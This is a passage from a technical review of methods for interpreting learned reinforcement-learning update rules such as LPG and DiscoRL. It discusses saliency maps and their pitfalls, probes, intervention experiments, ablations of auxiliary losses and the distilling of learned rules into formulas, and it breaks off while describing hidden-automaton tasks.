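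Confidence does not depend on the order of the entries, so the arbitrary ordering of the categories is not a problem. However, the plot does not show which category the vector favours. The vectors in the last two rows of the table have the same confidence but could represent opposite things.

The word "confidence" also suggests more than the calculation supports. Low entropy in a weather forecast means the forecaster is fairly sure, but in a vector with no preset meaning it means only that a few categories have most of the probability. If a rule used just two categories, with probabilities v and 1 − v, where v is the ordinary value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, confidence would be −0.69 at v = 0.5 and −0.20 at v = 0.95. It would therefore rise before a reward even though the vector contained only the value. It would also be −0.20 at v = 0.05, in a nearly hopeless position.

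Luo found a related effect in the categorical output for q. Agents with three different formats for this output all scored at least 0.997 in Catch, where 1 is perfect play, but their average predictions were spread over the equivalent of 2.22, 1.47 and 2.10 bins. So the output's format, as well as the task, can affect how widely an agent spreads its probability.

The shape of the spikes is some evidence that the predictions don't simply copy a long-horizon value. With a discount factor of 0.995, the value of a single reward of 1 is 0.61 when the reward is 100 steps away and climbs slowly to 0.95 at 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value rises much later, from less than 0.01 at 50 steps to 0.35 at 10. A narrow spike could therefore come from a short-horizon value or from another kind of prediction.

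Whether the spikes are informative also depends on how often large rewards occur. If an episode of 1,000 steps contains 20 large rewards at least 10 steps apart, a random step has a 20% chance of falling within the 10 steps before one. An analyst could count how many spikes come shortly before a large reward and how many large rewards come shortly after a spike, then repeat both counts after shifting the confidence curve by a random number of steps. The shift changes only when the spikes occur, so any drop in the counts must come from their timing.

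### How a gradient map is made

The second analysis looks for the parts of the screen that affect each output. Let x be the image and f(x) one number that the network computes from it. The gradient map gives each pixel p the size of the derivative of f with respect to that pixel's brightness:

Sₚ = |∂f(x)/∂xₚ|

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass. During training, it computes the effect of each weight on the loss, and here it continues back to the image to compute the effect of each pixel on f. A large Sₚ means that a very small change in the pixel's brightness would have a comparatively large effect on f. The experimenter then draws the map over the game screen, as colours or as contours around the largest values.

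Each map requires a single number f. The value is already a single number, and for the policy an experimenter can use the probability of the chosen action. There are many ways to get a single number from a prediction vector, but some are useless. For example, the entries of y always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero at every pixel. Either the confidence of y or the sum of the squared gradients of all its entries would work, but the two maps could look different.

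Another option is to use the logits, the unrestricted numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains why this is risky. If lᵢ is the logit for category i, then

yᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image x, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. If g were the brightness of the scoreboard, a gradient map of a logit could highlight the scoreboard even though y did not depend on it.

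### Distant enemies in Beam Rider

Oh and colleagues drew gradient maps for Beam Rider, a shooting game in which enemies approach a ship at the bottom of the screen. The discovered predictions depended most on distant enemies, the policy on nearby enemies, and the value on the scoreboard. Distant enemies usually matter later than near ones, so the maps fit the idea that the predictions anticipate events that do not yet call for action.

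Comparing the maps for different outputs is more informative than looking at any one map, because large, bright or sharp-edged objects can stand out in a gradient map regardless of what the network has learned. All the outputs here are computed from the same image, so a difference between their maps must come from the network or from the choice of f.

An ordinary value function can also depend on distant objects. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents similar maps for Enduro, a racing game, using a network with one stream for the value of the state and another for the advantages of the actions. The value stream depended on the horizon, where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage stream depended little on the image unless a car was immediately ahead. The division between near and far in Beam Rider resembles this one, which arose in outputs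 with preset meanings. Sensitivity to distant enemies is therefore weak evidence that y contains something other than value.

### Why gradient maps can mislead

A gradient measures how an output responds to very small changes in the input, but people usually want to know what would happen if an object were absent. Suppose an output detects an enemy from the brightness b of one pixel, using the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−20(b − 0.5))). When the enemy is fully visible, b is 1, the output is almost 1 and the gradient is only 0.0009, so the gradient map would be nearly blank at that pixel. Yet removing the enemy sets b to 0, and the output falls almost to 0.

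More elaborate methods do not necessarily solve this problem. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, for example, compare the image with a baseline such as a black screen. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible networks, such methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether an output increases with a given feature. Plain gradients do correctly show the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, the paper recommends running the network many times on altered inputs.

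Interpreting these maps adds further risks. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps, the general name for maps of this kind, to explain reinforcement-learning agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. Only three had further experimental evidence, and none of the 21 claims based on gradient maps did.

They then tested some typical interpretations with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter change the game's state, not just the pixels. Two of these tests are close to the Beam Rider findings.

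- **The scoreboard.** In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course in every case. Changes in saliency and changes in reward were only weakly correlated, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27.
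- **The distance of enemies.** Enemies near the player seemed more salient to people watching the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

A third test examined the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame, and the salient region should have moved with it when the bricks were shifted sideways. Instead, the tunnel's saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right, so the saliency map depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

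The same could be true in Beam Rider. Distant enemies always appear in the same part of the screen, so the vectors might be sensitive to that region even when it contains no enemy. One could check this directly by measuring the distance and saliency of every enemy over thousands of frames, then adding, removing and moving enemies. The Beam Rider reading may still be right, but the Amidar results show that a simple count can contradict an impression formed from a few frames.

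### Checks on saliency maps

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. A standard sanity check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and see whether the map changes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied this check to five methods that blur or hide parts of the screen instead of computing gradients. For one method, randomising the output layer changed the maps relatively little. A method with this weakness would be a poor choice for DiscoRL, because the policy and y share their early layers and differ mainly in their output layers.

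*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that plain gradient maps for VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, passed both a test that randomises the network's weights and one that randomises its training data. These results indicate that the maps do more than trace edges in the image, but they don't establish what an object in the map means to the agent.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the agent's output. They started with a hidden screen, uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time in order of saliency, and recorded how quickly the original output returned. The methods performed quite differently for state values and for advantages. A method that works for DiscoRL's value output may therefore work badly for its policy, so each output needs its own test. For y, the natural measure would be the divergence between the vectors produced on the partly uncovered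 screen and on the full one.

Saliency maps can still lead to correct predictions about which visual changes will hurt an agent's performance. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, summed the saliency over each object and averaged the sums over 50 frames. Late in training on Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for two value-based methods, DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the performance of the value-based agents collapsed, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The differences between methods also appeared with three other kinds of saliency map.

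This procedure would suit Beam Rider. An experimenter would label distant enemies, near enemies, the ship and the scoreboard, then calculate each object's share of the saliency for y, z, the policy and the value. Finally, they would change the objects one at a time. Beylier and colleagues computed their profiles from a layer shared by the policy and the value, so a study of DiscoRL would have to compute a separate profile for each output.

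Even then, no one has an independent account of how the agent works to check the map against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a copy of the Atari console that supports gradients and whose mechanism is fully known. Its memory and screen match those of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 supported games. In principle, a researcher could connect the agent to this console and calculate how y changes with the byte of memory that stores an enemy's position, which is closer to the question of interest than how y changes with a pixel's brightness. The console's gradients come from a smoothed approximation, so the researcher would have to confirm the result by changing the byte and measuring the change in y.

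### Probes for future entropy and large rewards

The third analysis quantifies the patterns in the time plots. Oh and colleagues collected data from agents on 10 Atari games and trained separate probes to predict two quantities from each of y, z, the policy and the value.

- **Future policy entropy** measures how evenly the agent will divide probability among its actions at a later step. With 18 actions, it ranges from 0, when the agent is certain to choose one action, to 2.89, when all actions are equally likely. The score was R².
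- **Large-reward events** record whether a large reward is coming. The score was accuracy, the proportion of correct answers.

The analysis used fivefold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been the test set. Both quantities were easier to predict from y and z than from the policy or the value.

This is better evidence than the plots and maps because it covers more games and tests the probes on held-out data. It also compares y with the policy and the value. If y were just a copy of either one in another format, it would not have scored higher in a fair comparison.

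But the comparison was not entirely fair, because the probes for the high-dimensional outputs, y and z, were larger and so had an advantage in capacity as well as in information. Even with hidden layers of equal width, the probes' first layers would differ greatly in size. A first layer of 64 units has 38,400 weights if its input is a vector of 600 numbers, 1,152 if it is a policy over 18 actions, and 64 if it is a single value.

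Two comparisons would help show whether the probe results for y depend on its content or only on its size. One would use the full categorical output of q, which is almost the same length as y and contains more information than the value, which is its average. The other would use 600 random weighted sums of the network's last shared layer, which may already contain much of the information about upcoming events. If the random sums did as well as y, the probe result would reflect the network's features rather than what the update rule teaches the agent to predict.

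The agent's own policy prediction p(s, a) is another natural baseline for predicting future policy entropy. The entropy of p can be computed directly from its probabilities, so a probe that reads p could show whether y adds any information about the next step. At longer delays y might have a clearer advantage, since p is trained to predict only one step ahead.

A probe's score also depends on how the data are split. Consecutive screens in an Atari game are nearly identical, so if neighbouring steps are divided between the training and test sets, a probe can score well by matching test steps to nearly identical training steps. Keeping each episode within one set reduces this leak but may not remove it, because Atari games vary little between episodes and a trained agent may repeat nearly the same route. Any such leak would favour y and z, because a vector of 600 numbers identifies a moment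 far more precisely than a single value does.

Accuracy can be misleading for rare events. If a large reward is coming on 5% of steps, a probe that never predicts one is 95% accurate. A useful probe that detects 60% of the events and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other steps is only 96.1% accurate. Accuracy is easy to interpret if the test set contains equal numbers of steps with and without a large reward coming. Otherwise, the analyst should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

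People also chose both quantities, which correspond closely to the patterns in the time plots, since a strong action preference means low policy entropy. A high score does not show that these quantities are the best description of y, or that the update rule uses the information.

### Why the findings differ from those for LPG

LPG's vector looked like a set of value estimates, while DiscoRL's seems to contain information that the value lacks. This may be because LPG's vector has to serve as a value function, whereas a DiscoRL agent already has q. Repeating that value in y would add little, and meta-training can favor a rule that makes y predict something else.

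Two states can have similar values even when their rewards differ in size and timing. In Ms Pacman, for example, one state might lead to 20 dots, worth 10 points each, over the next 20 steps, while another leads to a single ghost worth 200 points after 9 steps.

| | Value at γ = 0.995 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Large reward within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dots | 191 | 88 | No |
| One ghost | 191 | 77 | Yes |

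An agent that has only the value at a discount factor of 0.995 cannot tell these states apart, but it could if it also had a prediction of large rewards or a second value at 0.9. The large-reward result is therefore compatible with DiscoRL's vectors containing values at several discount factors, as LPG's do. Future policy entropy is harder to explain this way because it describes the agent's behaviour rather than its reward. Entropy and reward are probably correlated, though, since agents tend to act decisively when a lot of reward depends on what they do.

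The agent could also learn both quantities by bootstrapping. If they are written as general value functions, the cumulant would be the policy's entropy at each step, or 1 whenever a reward exceeds some threshold. The meta-network receives the rewards and the agent's policy, so it has the inputs needed for either target. This is an inference from the architecture, and the probes do not test how the agent learned the information.

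The difference between LPG and DiscoRL may also be partly a difference between the experiments.

| | LPG | Disco57 |
|---|---|---|
| Value function in the agent | None | q, trained with Retrace |
| Where the researchers examined the predictions | New grid worlds | Atari games from the training set |
| What the probes predicted | True values at discount factors from 0.995 to 0.9 | Future policy entropy and large-reward events |
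| What they compared the predictions with | A TD(λ) value at 0.995 | The agent's policy and value |
| Result | The vector contained values at several discount factors | The vectors did better than the policy or the value |

Oh and colleagues did not test whether LPG's y predicts future policy entropy. It might, because the update rule receives the probability of each chosen action. The probes of DiscoRL also do not show how well its y and z encode true values.

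Grid worlds would allow the same tests on both systems. If h lists the policy's entropy in each state, the expected entropy after k steps is Pᵏh, where P is the transition matrix also used to compute the true values. Researchers could test the proposed explanation by meta-training two rules that differ only in whether the agent has q. If y is less value-like when q is present, the explanation is probably right.

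### Repeating the analyses with the released rule

Outside researchers can repeat the three analyses only with Disco103, whose vectors may not predict the same things as Disco57's. Breakout in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, seems a convenient place to start. In Luo's experiments, Disco103 failed at the full Atari version of Pong but learned to play MinAtar's Breakout, with an average return of 9.8. MinAtar represents each kind of object in a separate layer of a small grid, so researchers don't need to label pixels, and its Breakout has no scoreboard. A researcher could record the confidence of y as the ball approaches the paddle, add up the gradients for each kind of object, and then move the ball or remove bricks to see whether y changes as the gradients suggest.

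## What changes when the predictions are perturbed or removed

A probe tests what information a prediction vector contains. To test whether the agent's learning depends on the vector, the experimenter intervenes by changing or removing it and keeping everything else the same. Any difference in the result must then come from the change.

Predictions can affect learning as inputs to the update rule and through any layers they share with the policy. Most experiments block only one of these routes, or both at once. Researchers usually measure how well agents perform after many updates.

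### Replacing LPG's vector with a value function

LPG did much better on its training environments than LPG-V, which has an ordinary value function in place of y. In nine of the 15 environments, the agent is a table with no shared layers, so any advantage LPG has there must come from how the update rule uses y.

Oh and colleagues also found that LPG-V was stable during meta-training, even without the regularisation terms, but produced a poorer rule. LPG was harder to train but eventually produced a better one. This fits the idea that learning what to predict allows more possible rules but makes a good one harder to find.

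Testing another version that receives TD(λ) values at several discount factors would help show which property of y matters. If it matched LPG, the additional horizons could explain the gap between LPG and LPG-V. If it did no better than LPG-V, something else about y would have to matter.

Oh and colleagues also removed parts of LPG's meta-training one at a time and tracked the average normalised return over the 15 environments. Without the entropy bonus on y, meta-training tended to become very unstable, and performance fell. The same happened without the penalties on large π̂ and ŷ.

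The entropy result need not concern what y predicts, because a vector that puts nearly all its probability on one category is also hard to change. If softmax produces y from logits lᵢ, the gradient of the prediction loss is

∂KL(y ‖ ŷ)/∂lᵢ = yᵢ [log(yᵢ/ŷᵢ) − KL(y ‖ ŷ)]

With two categories and a target of (0.1, 0.9), the gradient is as follows.

| Prediction | Divergence from the target | Size of the gradient for each logit |
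|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.549 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 2.29 | 0.009 |

The second prediction is much further from the target, but its gradient is about 60 times smaller. An entropy bonus could therefore help just by keeping the predictions trainable.

### Perturbing later predictions in DiscoRL

The *Nature* article on DiscoRL tests directly for bootstrapping. The researchers took 16 random trajectories, changed the prediction z at a later step, and measured how much the target ẑ for the present step changed. The targets changed strongly, so DiscoRL's update rule uses later predictions to build present targets.

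For hand-designed methods, the effect of changing a prediction follows from the formula. In TD(λ), the value k steps ahead enters the current target with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹γᵏ. The table shows how much the target moves when that later value rises by 1, with γ = 0.995.

| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal-difference learning | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
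| Five-step targets | 0 | 0.975 | 0 | 0 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| Full return, no bootstrapping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learned rule has no such formula, but the same measurement gives its profile, showing which later steps its targets depend on.

This test gives better evidence for bootstrapping than LPG's heat maps, because it keeps the rewards fixed and changes only a prediction. The LPG paper reports no such test, although it would be easy to run by changing y at the end of a trajectory, rerunning the LSTM and checking whether ŷ at the start changes.

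The size of the effect depends on how the experimenter changes z. A small network reduces z's 600 entries to one number before the main LSTM receives it, so many changes to z will have almost no effect, and a random perturbation may understate how much the rule depends on z. A very large perturbation may produce a vector that no agent outputs, and the rule's response to it would be weak evidence of how the rule behaves in normal training.

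The test also does not show what z means, because predictions of value, large rewards or future policy entropy could all bootstrap in this way.

### Zeroing the predictions in Ms Pacman

A further experiment in the *Nature* article tested whether bootstrapping matters for performance. The researchers used the trained rule to train agents on Ms Pacman, but replaced the rule's y and z inputs with zeros.

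| Condition | Inputs used for the targets ŷ and ẑ | Inputs used for the policy target π̂ | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | y and z | y and z | Best |
| Zeros for the prediction targets only | Zeros | y and z | Substantially worse |
| Zeros for all targets | Zeros | Zeros | Worse still |

When zeros replace the agent's later predictions only where the prediction targets are computed, the agent still learns predictions but cannot build them from later ones. Performance drops, which indicates that bootstrapping matters.

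The further drop with zeros for all targets is evidence that the rule also uses y and z to update the policy. In both zeroed conditions, the agent trains its predictions towards targets computed without y or z, so any benefit from shared layers should be similar. The main difference is whether the policy target can depend on the predictions. If y and z helped only as auxiliary tasks, removing them from the policy target should have had little effect.

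The experiment covers one game, which was also in Disco57's training set. Replacing the predictions with zeros may also give the rule an input it never received during meta-training. Softmax turns zeroed logits into equal probabilities for all categories, while zeroed probabilities don't form a probability distribution. Part of the damage could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

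A fairer test than zeroing the predictions would be to replace them with those from another, randomly chosen state in the same batch. These have realistic values but no longer match the state. If this shuffling hurt performance as much as zeroing, the rule would depend on the information about each particular state.

### Why the replacement matters: Luo's memory experiments

Luo's experiments on Disco103's persistent memory show how much it can matter what replaces that memory. Luo trained donor agents for 400 updates on Catch, with rewards scaled to a thousandth of their usual size, then copied the rule's memory into the training of new agents. In some runs, Luo restored the copied memory after every update to keep it fixed. Scores run from about 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play, and each condition had 12 runs.

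| Memory during training | Final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, free to change | 0.679 | 0.345 to 0.905 |
| Fixed, from a donor with the same reward scale | 0.933 | 0.700 to 0.982 |
| Fixed, random | 0.445 | 0.160 to 0.677 |
| Fixed, from a donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.017 | 0.004 to 0.068 |

In a separate set of runs, holding the memory at zero cut the score from 0.828 to 0.004. The agents needed a memory suited to the reward scale, and zero was a bad setting. A fixed memory from a suitable donor worked about as well as a changing one, even though it contained nothing about the new agent, so the rule did not need to keep track of each agent's history.

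An unsuitable memory did less damage when agents could update it. Agents that started with the wrong donor's memory and then updated it normally scored 0.531. When rewards were a thousand times their usual size, all the memory conditions in the donor experiment scored above 0.99, so the apparent importance of the same intervention can depend heavily on the task.

Results on simplified Atari games varied just as much. In MinAtar's Breakout at the normal reward scale, agents collected about 0.09 reward per step whether or not Luo held the memory at zero. In Freeway, holding it at zero reduced the rate from 0.0096 to 0.0001. A result from one game, including the Ms Pacman result, is therefore weak evidence for a general claim about what a rule needs.

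The memory also illustrates the gap between information being present and being used. Across the Catch runs, differences between reward scales accounted for at least 97% of the variance in each of the memory's two parts, so a probe could probably read the reward scale from it easily. Luo then used 96 runs with targeted changes to find which directions in the memory affected learning, but none of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect. The memory as a whole matters in Catch, but the experiments did not identify which part of its content is responsible.

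### Meta-training without the predictions or without the value

Zeroing an input disables part of a finished rule. Another approach is to meta-train a new rule without the component from the start, so that the rule can learn to compensate. In ablations of this kind on Atari, reported in the *Nature* article, rules discovered without y and z performed worse than the full version, and removing the action value q also greatly reduced performance.

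The result for y and z shows that discovery benefits from having them, but not how. Without them, the new rule loses them as inputs, and its agents also lose the auxiliary training that would have shaped their shared layers. The Ms Pacman experiment is more informative here because its agents keep their prediction outputs throughout.

The result for q shows that y and z did not fully replace it. In principle they could have, since LPG's y contains enough information to recover values. But without q, meta-training has to discover long-term value estimation as well as everything else, and its budget may have been too small.

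This ablation also produced the two rules needed for the test proposed in the previous section, one with q and one without. But the published comparison covers only performance, and the public weights do not include the ablated rules.

### Removing the auxiliary losses from Disco103

Luo removed the losses that train the extra outputs and left the released rule unchanged. The paper's appendix lists these as the losses for y, z and the policy prediction p. The policy and the action value q continued to learn as usual. The effects cannot be attributed to y and z alone, because Luo also removed the loss for p, whose meaning the designers fixed.

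The experiment used Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, on grids of two sizes. Each run lasted 3,000 updates, or 174,000 steps. In some runs the task changed halfway through. The table shows how much the final score changed when Luo removed the losses, over 18 pairs of runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Task | 8×8 grid | 16×16 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.000 [−0.005, 0.002] | −0.764 [−0.949, −0.508] |
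| Actions reversed halfway | −0.010 [−0.037, 0.052] | −0.716 [−0.880, −0.492] |
| Reward moved halfway | −0.020 [−0.027, −0.015] | −0.428 [−0.645, −0.237] |

On the small grid, removing the losses made almost no difference to the final score. On the large grid without a change, complete agents averaged 0.990 and agents without the losses averaged 0.221. All 18 complete agents reached a score of 0.8 in the second half of training, but only four of the 18 agents without the losses did.

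The larger task is harder in several ways. The ball takes about twice as long to fall, so rewards are more delayed and the agent receives about half as many in the same number of steps. Random play also catches the ball half as often. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't show whether agents without the losses would eventually learn, since a low score after 174,000 steps could mean only that they learn more slowly.

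On the small grid, removing the losses sometimes raised the average score over the rest of training, by 0.062 after the actions were reversed and by 0.125 after the reward moved. This may be because predictions learned before the change were wrong afterwards, and the rule kept using them until training corrected them.

Removing the losses on y and z affects both routes. The two predictions no longer shape the shared layers. The rule still receives them as inputs, but they now come from untrained final layers, so they drift as the shared layers change instead of following the rule's targets. The drop on the large grid could come from poorer features, misleading inputs or both.

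| Experiment | New rule meta-trained? | Agent trains y and z? | What the rule receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL on Ms Pacman, zeros for all targets | No | Yes, towards altered targets | Zeros in place of y and z |
| DiscoRL on Atari, without learned predictions | Yes | No | No y or z |
| Disco103 on Catch, without auxiliary losses | No | No | Untrained y and z |

Separate runs that removed the loss for y, z or p one at a time would show which output matters.

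### When an output matters as a regulariser

If removing only y or z harmed an agent, the cause might be the loss of a regulariser rather than the loss of what that vector predicts. Training an extra output can keep the network in a state from which it learns well, regardless of what the output predicts.

Luo and Li examine Disco103 when several agents learn together. They describe an auxiliary output with 600 categories whose probabilities stayed nearly equal. Removing this output's loss still lowered the policy's entropy. They conclude that training the output acts as an implicit entropy regulariser, which stops the policy from settling on a few actions too early.

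The reported entropy of the output, 8.485 nats, is too high for a single distribution over 600 categories, which can have at most ln 600, or 6.40 nats. The figure could be in bits, where the maximum is 9.23, or a total over several distributions. Because this discrepancy is unresolved, the figure doesn't show how uniform the output was. It is also unclear whether the finding concerns y or z, since both have 600 categories. In the paper, zₜ stands for the rule's whole internal state, including its memory, not for DiscoRL's prediction vector z.

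The effect on the policy is easier to interpret. Luo and Li report a p-value of 0.00049 for it. Their main tests compare 12 paired blocks of runs by trying all 4,096 ways of flipping the signs of the differences, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/4,096, or 0.00049. If this result comes from the same test, the difference went in the same direction in all 12 blocks.

A small example shows how a nearly uniform output could have this effect. Suppose the policy and the auxiliary output share one feature, h. The policy chooses between two actions whose logits differ by 4h, and the auxiliary logits are proportional to h. If the auxiliary target is uniform, training pushes h towards zero.

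| Shared feature h | Probability of the favoured action | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.37 |

Halving h makes the policy much less certain, although the auxiliary output predicts nothing about the environment. Removing the auxiliary loss might affect the policy by letting h grow, which would lower the policy's entropy. Removing the loss also changes the update rule's inputs, which could alter the policy target directly.

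However, a nearly uniform vector can still contain information despite its high entropy. If half of the 600 categories have probabilities 20% above the average and the other half 20% below it, the entropy is 6.38 nats, or 99.7% of the maximum. Which half is higher could vary with the state, and a probe could then use that pattern to get information about the state.

Several controls would help separate content from regularisation.

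| Change to the agent | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Stop the losses for y and z from changing the shared layers | Whether the rule benefits from the predictions without their effect on features |
| Train y and z normally, but give the rule predictions from other states | Whether the effect on features is enough without informative inputs |
| Train y and z towards targets from other states | Whether any extra training task of this form helps |
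| Remove the losses and add an entropy bonus to the policy | Whether higher policy entropy accounts for the benefit |

The last control needs tuning, because an entropy bonus can also hurt performance. Luo added one to complete Disco103 agents in DeepSea, where the agent must make a long series of correct choices to find a reward. With the bonus, most runs solved the task up to a depth of 10, compared with 12 for ordinary Disco103. The agents with the bonus also used a different learning rate, so the bonus may not be the only cause.

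Shared features cannot explain the results for LPG's table-based agents, because those agents have no shared features. They also cannot easily explain the Ms Pacman result on their own, since performance fell further when the policy target was computed without y and z. But the rule might use the predictions mainly to keep its policy targets moderate. If so, a suitable constant could work nearly as well. Replacing y and z with their averages over many states would test this.

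### Reading the update rule itself

Another approach is to study how the rule turns its inputs into updates. If a short formula can replace the network, the formula shows what each input does. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* for a much simpler learned rule.

Their rule learns how far a policy should move in one round of training. Its inputs are the action's advantage A and the ratio ρ between the action's new and old probabilities. The agent maximises the average of ρA − f(ρ, A), where f is a penalty for moving too far. Lu and colleagues first meta-trained a small neural network to serve as f. They then plotted its behaviour over ρ and A and wrote a formula with the same main features:

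- If A ≥ 0, f = max(0, (ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh((ρ − 1)A/2)).
- If A < 0, f = max(0, A log ρ − 0.6 tanh(A log ρ/0.6)).

The derivative of ρA − f with respect to ρ shows which way the agent will push the action's probability. The table compares it with PPO, a widely used hand-designed method that stops pushing once the probability has moved 20% in the desired direction.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | Push under PPO | Push under the discovered formula |
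|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

For a good action, the push fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed limit. For a bad action, it reverses once the probability has fallen far enough, restoring some of the lost probability. These properties follow from the formula, without training an agent. Lu and colleagues also trained agents with the formula in place of the network, and it performed well on simulated robot tasks, including tasks they had not used for discovery. This check is important because a formula can resemble a network on a plot and still miss something that learning depends on.

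LPG and DiscoRL are much harder to summarise than the penalty f, which depends on two numbers. An LPG target can depend on six inputs at each of 20 steps. DiscoRL adds a second prediction vector and a persistent memory, which Luo notes Discovered Policy Optimisation lacks. A formula for Disco103 might therefore hold only for one state of the memory.

For LPG, a reasonable starting point is the policy signal π̂. A researcher could record many trajectories and compute the temporal-difference error at each step, using φ(y) as the value after fitting a scale and an offset, since φ(y) may have a different scale from the rewards. A regression could then predict π̂ at each step from the present and later errors. In generalised advantage estimation, a common hand-designed method, the error k steps later has weight (γλ)ᵏ. If similar weights explained most of the variation in π̂, LPG would be using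 φ(y) much as an actor-critic method uses a value. The researcher could then train new agents with the fitted formula in place of π̂. If they learned as well as ordinary LPG agents, the formula would have captured the part of the policy update that matters in those environments.

Researchers can also search for readable rules from the start, for example by having a language model propose them as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with evolving neural networks, using interpretability as one criterion. A researcher can read the target for each prediction directly from a rule written as code, but may still need experiments to find out the rule's effects over thousands of updates.

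## Tests on agents whose predictions have a known meaning

The entries of LPG's and DiscoRL's prediction vectors have no predefined meaning, so when a probe of one fails, the problem could be the vector or the probe. Experimenters can check the inspection methods on other agents. They can compare a prediction with its target if the designer chose that target, and they can test whether a probe recovers something the designer knows but the agent cannot observe, such as the value of a face-down card.

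### Learned signals in a fixed form

*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent whose predictions have a partly preset meaning. Each prediction is a general value function, the discounted sum of some signal, but a neural network learns what the signal is. This "question network" takes observations from the steps after the prediction as input and outputs 128 signals, each between about −1.57 and 1.57. In Atari games it also outputs a discount factor for each signal. A second network, which contains the policy, learns to predict the discounted sums. Meta-learning adjusts the question network so that learning these predictions helps the policy. The predictions affect the policy only through the layers they share with it.

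In the strictest test, the predictions alone trained the shared layers. The agent still learned optimal policies in two grid worlds, while agents that predicted random signals or the next reward did notably worse. In a more ordinary test on 57 Atari games, the policy's loss also trained the shared layers. On the ten games where a hand-designed auxiliary task had helped most, the learned signals improved performance a lot on six, improved it slightly on two and reduced it on two.

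Veeriah and colleagues did not report what the learned signals looked like, and none of the paper's 12 figures plots one. The only evidence about the signals comes from the agents' scores, which show that the signals were useful but not what they represented.

The learned signals might not have been about anything easy to describe. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether the question network merely passes the main loss to the shared layers by a longer route. If so, a signal would be whatever target pushes those layers in a direction that already reduces the main loss. The gains on Atari suggest that the signals added something on those games, but they don't show what it was.

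The fixed form would make the signals easy to inspect. In a grid world, an experimenter could freeze the question network, plot each signal over the squares and see whether it peaks at an object or a doorway. The experimenter could then compute the true value of each prediction from the formula for ordinary values, v = (I − γP)⁻¹c, with the learned signal c in place of the reward. Neither step is possible with LPG, because its targets have no such formula.

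*Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (Kearney, Günther and colleagues, 2021) tested learned signals in Monsoon World, an environment with a known hidden state, the season. The agent earns a reward of 1 by watering its field in a drought or leaving it alone in a monsoon, but it cannot observe the season. An agent with only its observations did no better than chance. A second agent also received two predictions that experts had designed to reveal the time until each season, and it acted almost optimally. A third agent learned what its two extra predictions should be about and did as well as the second.

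The policy takes these predictions as input, so the score is evidence about what information they carry. The third agent could hardly have done so well unless its predictions carried information about the season and the policy used it. But the time until the next monsoon and the time until the next drought would both reveal the season, so the score doesn't show what the predictions were of. Each learned signal was a weighted sum of the current observation, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, so printing a few weights would have answered the question, but Kearney and colleagues did not print them.

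### Hidden automata

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built tasks whose hidden state the experimenter knows at every step. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another as it receives symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for instance, the agent earns the reward if the full sequence has an even number of 1s.

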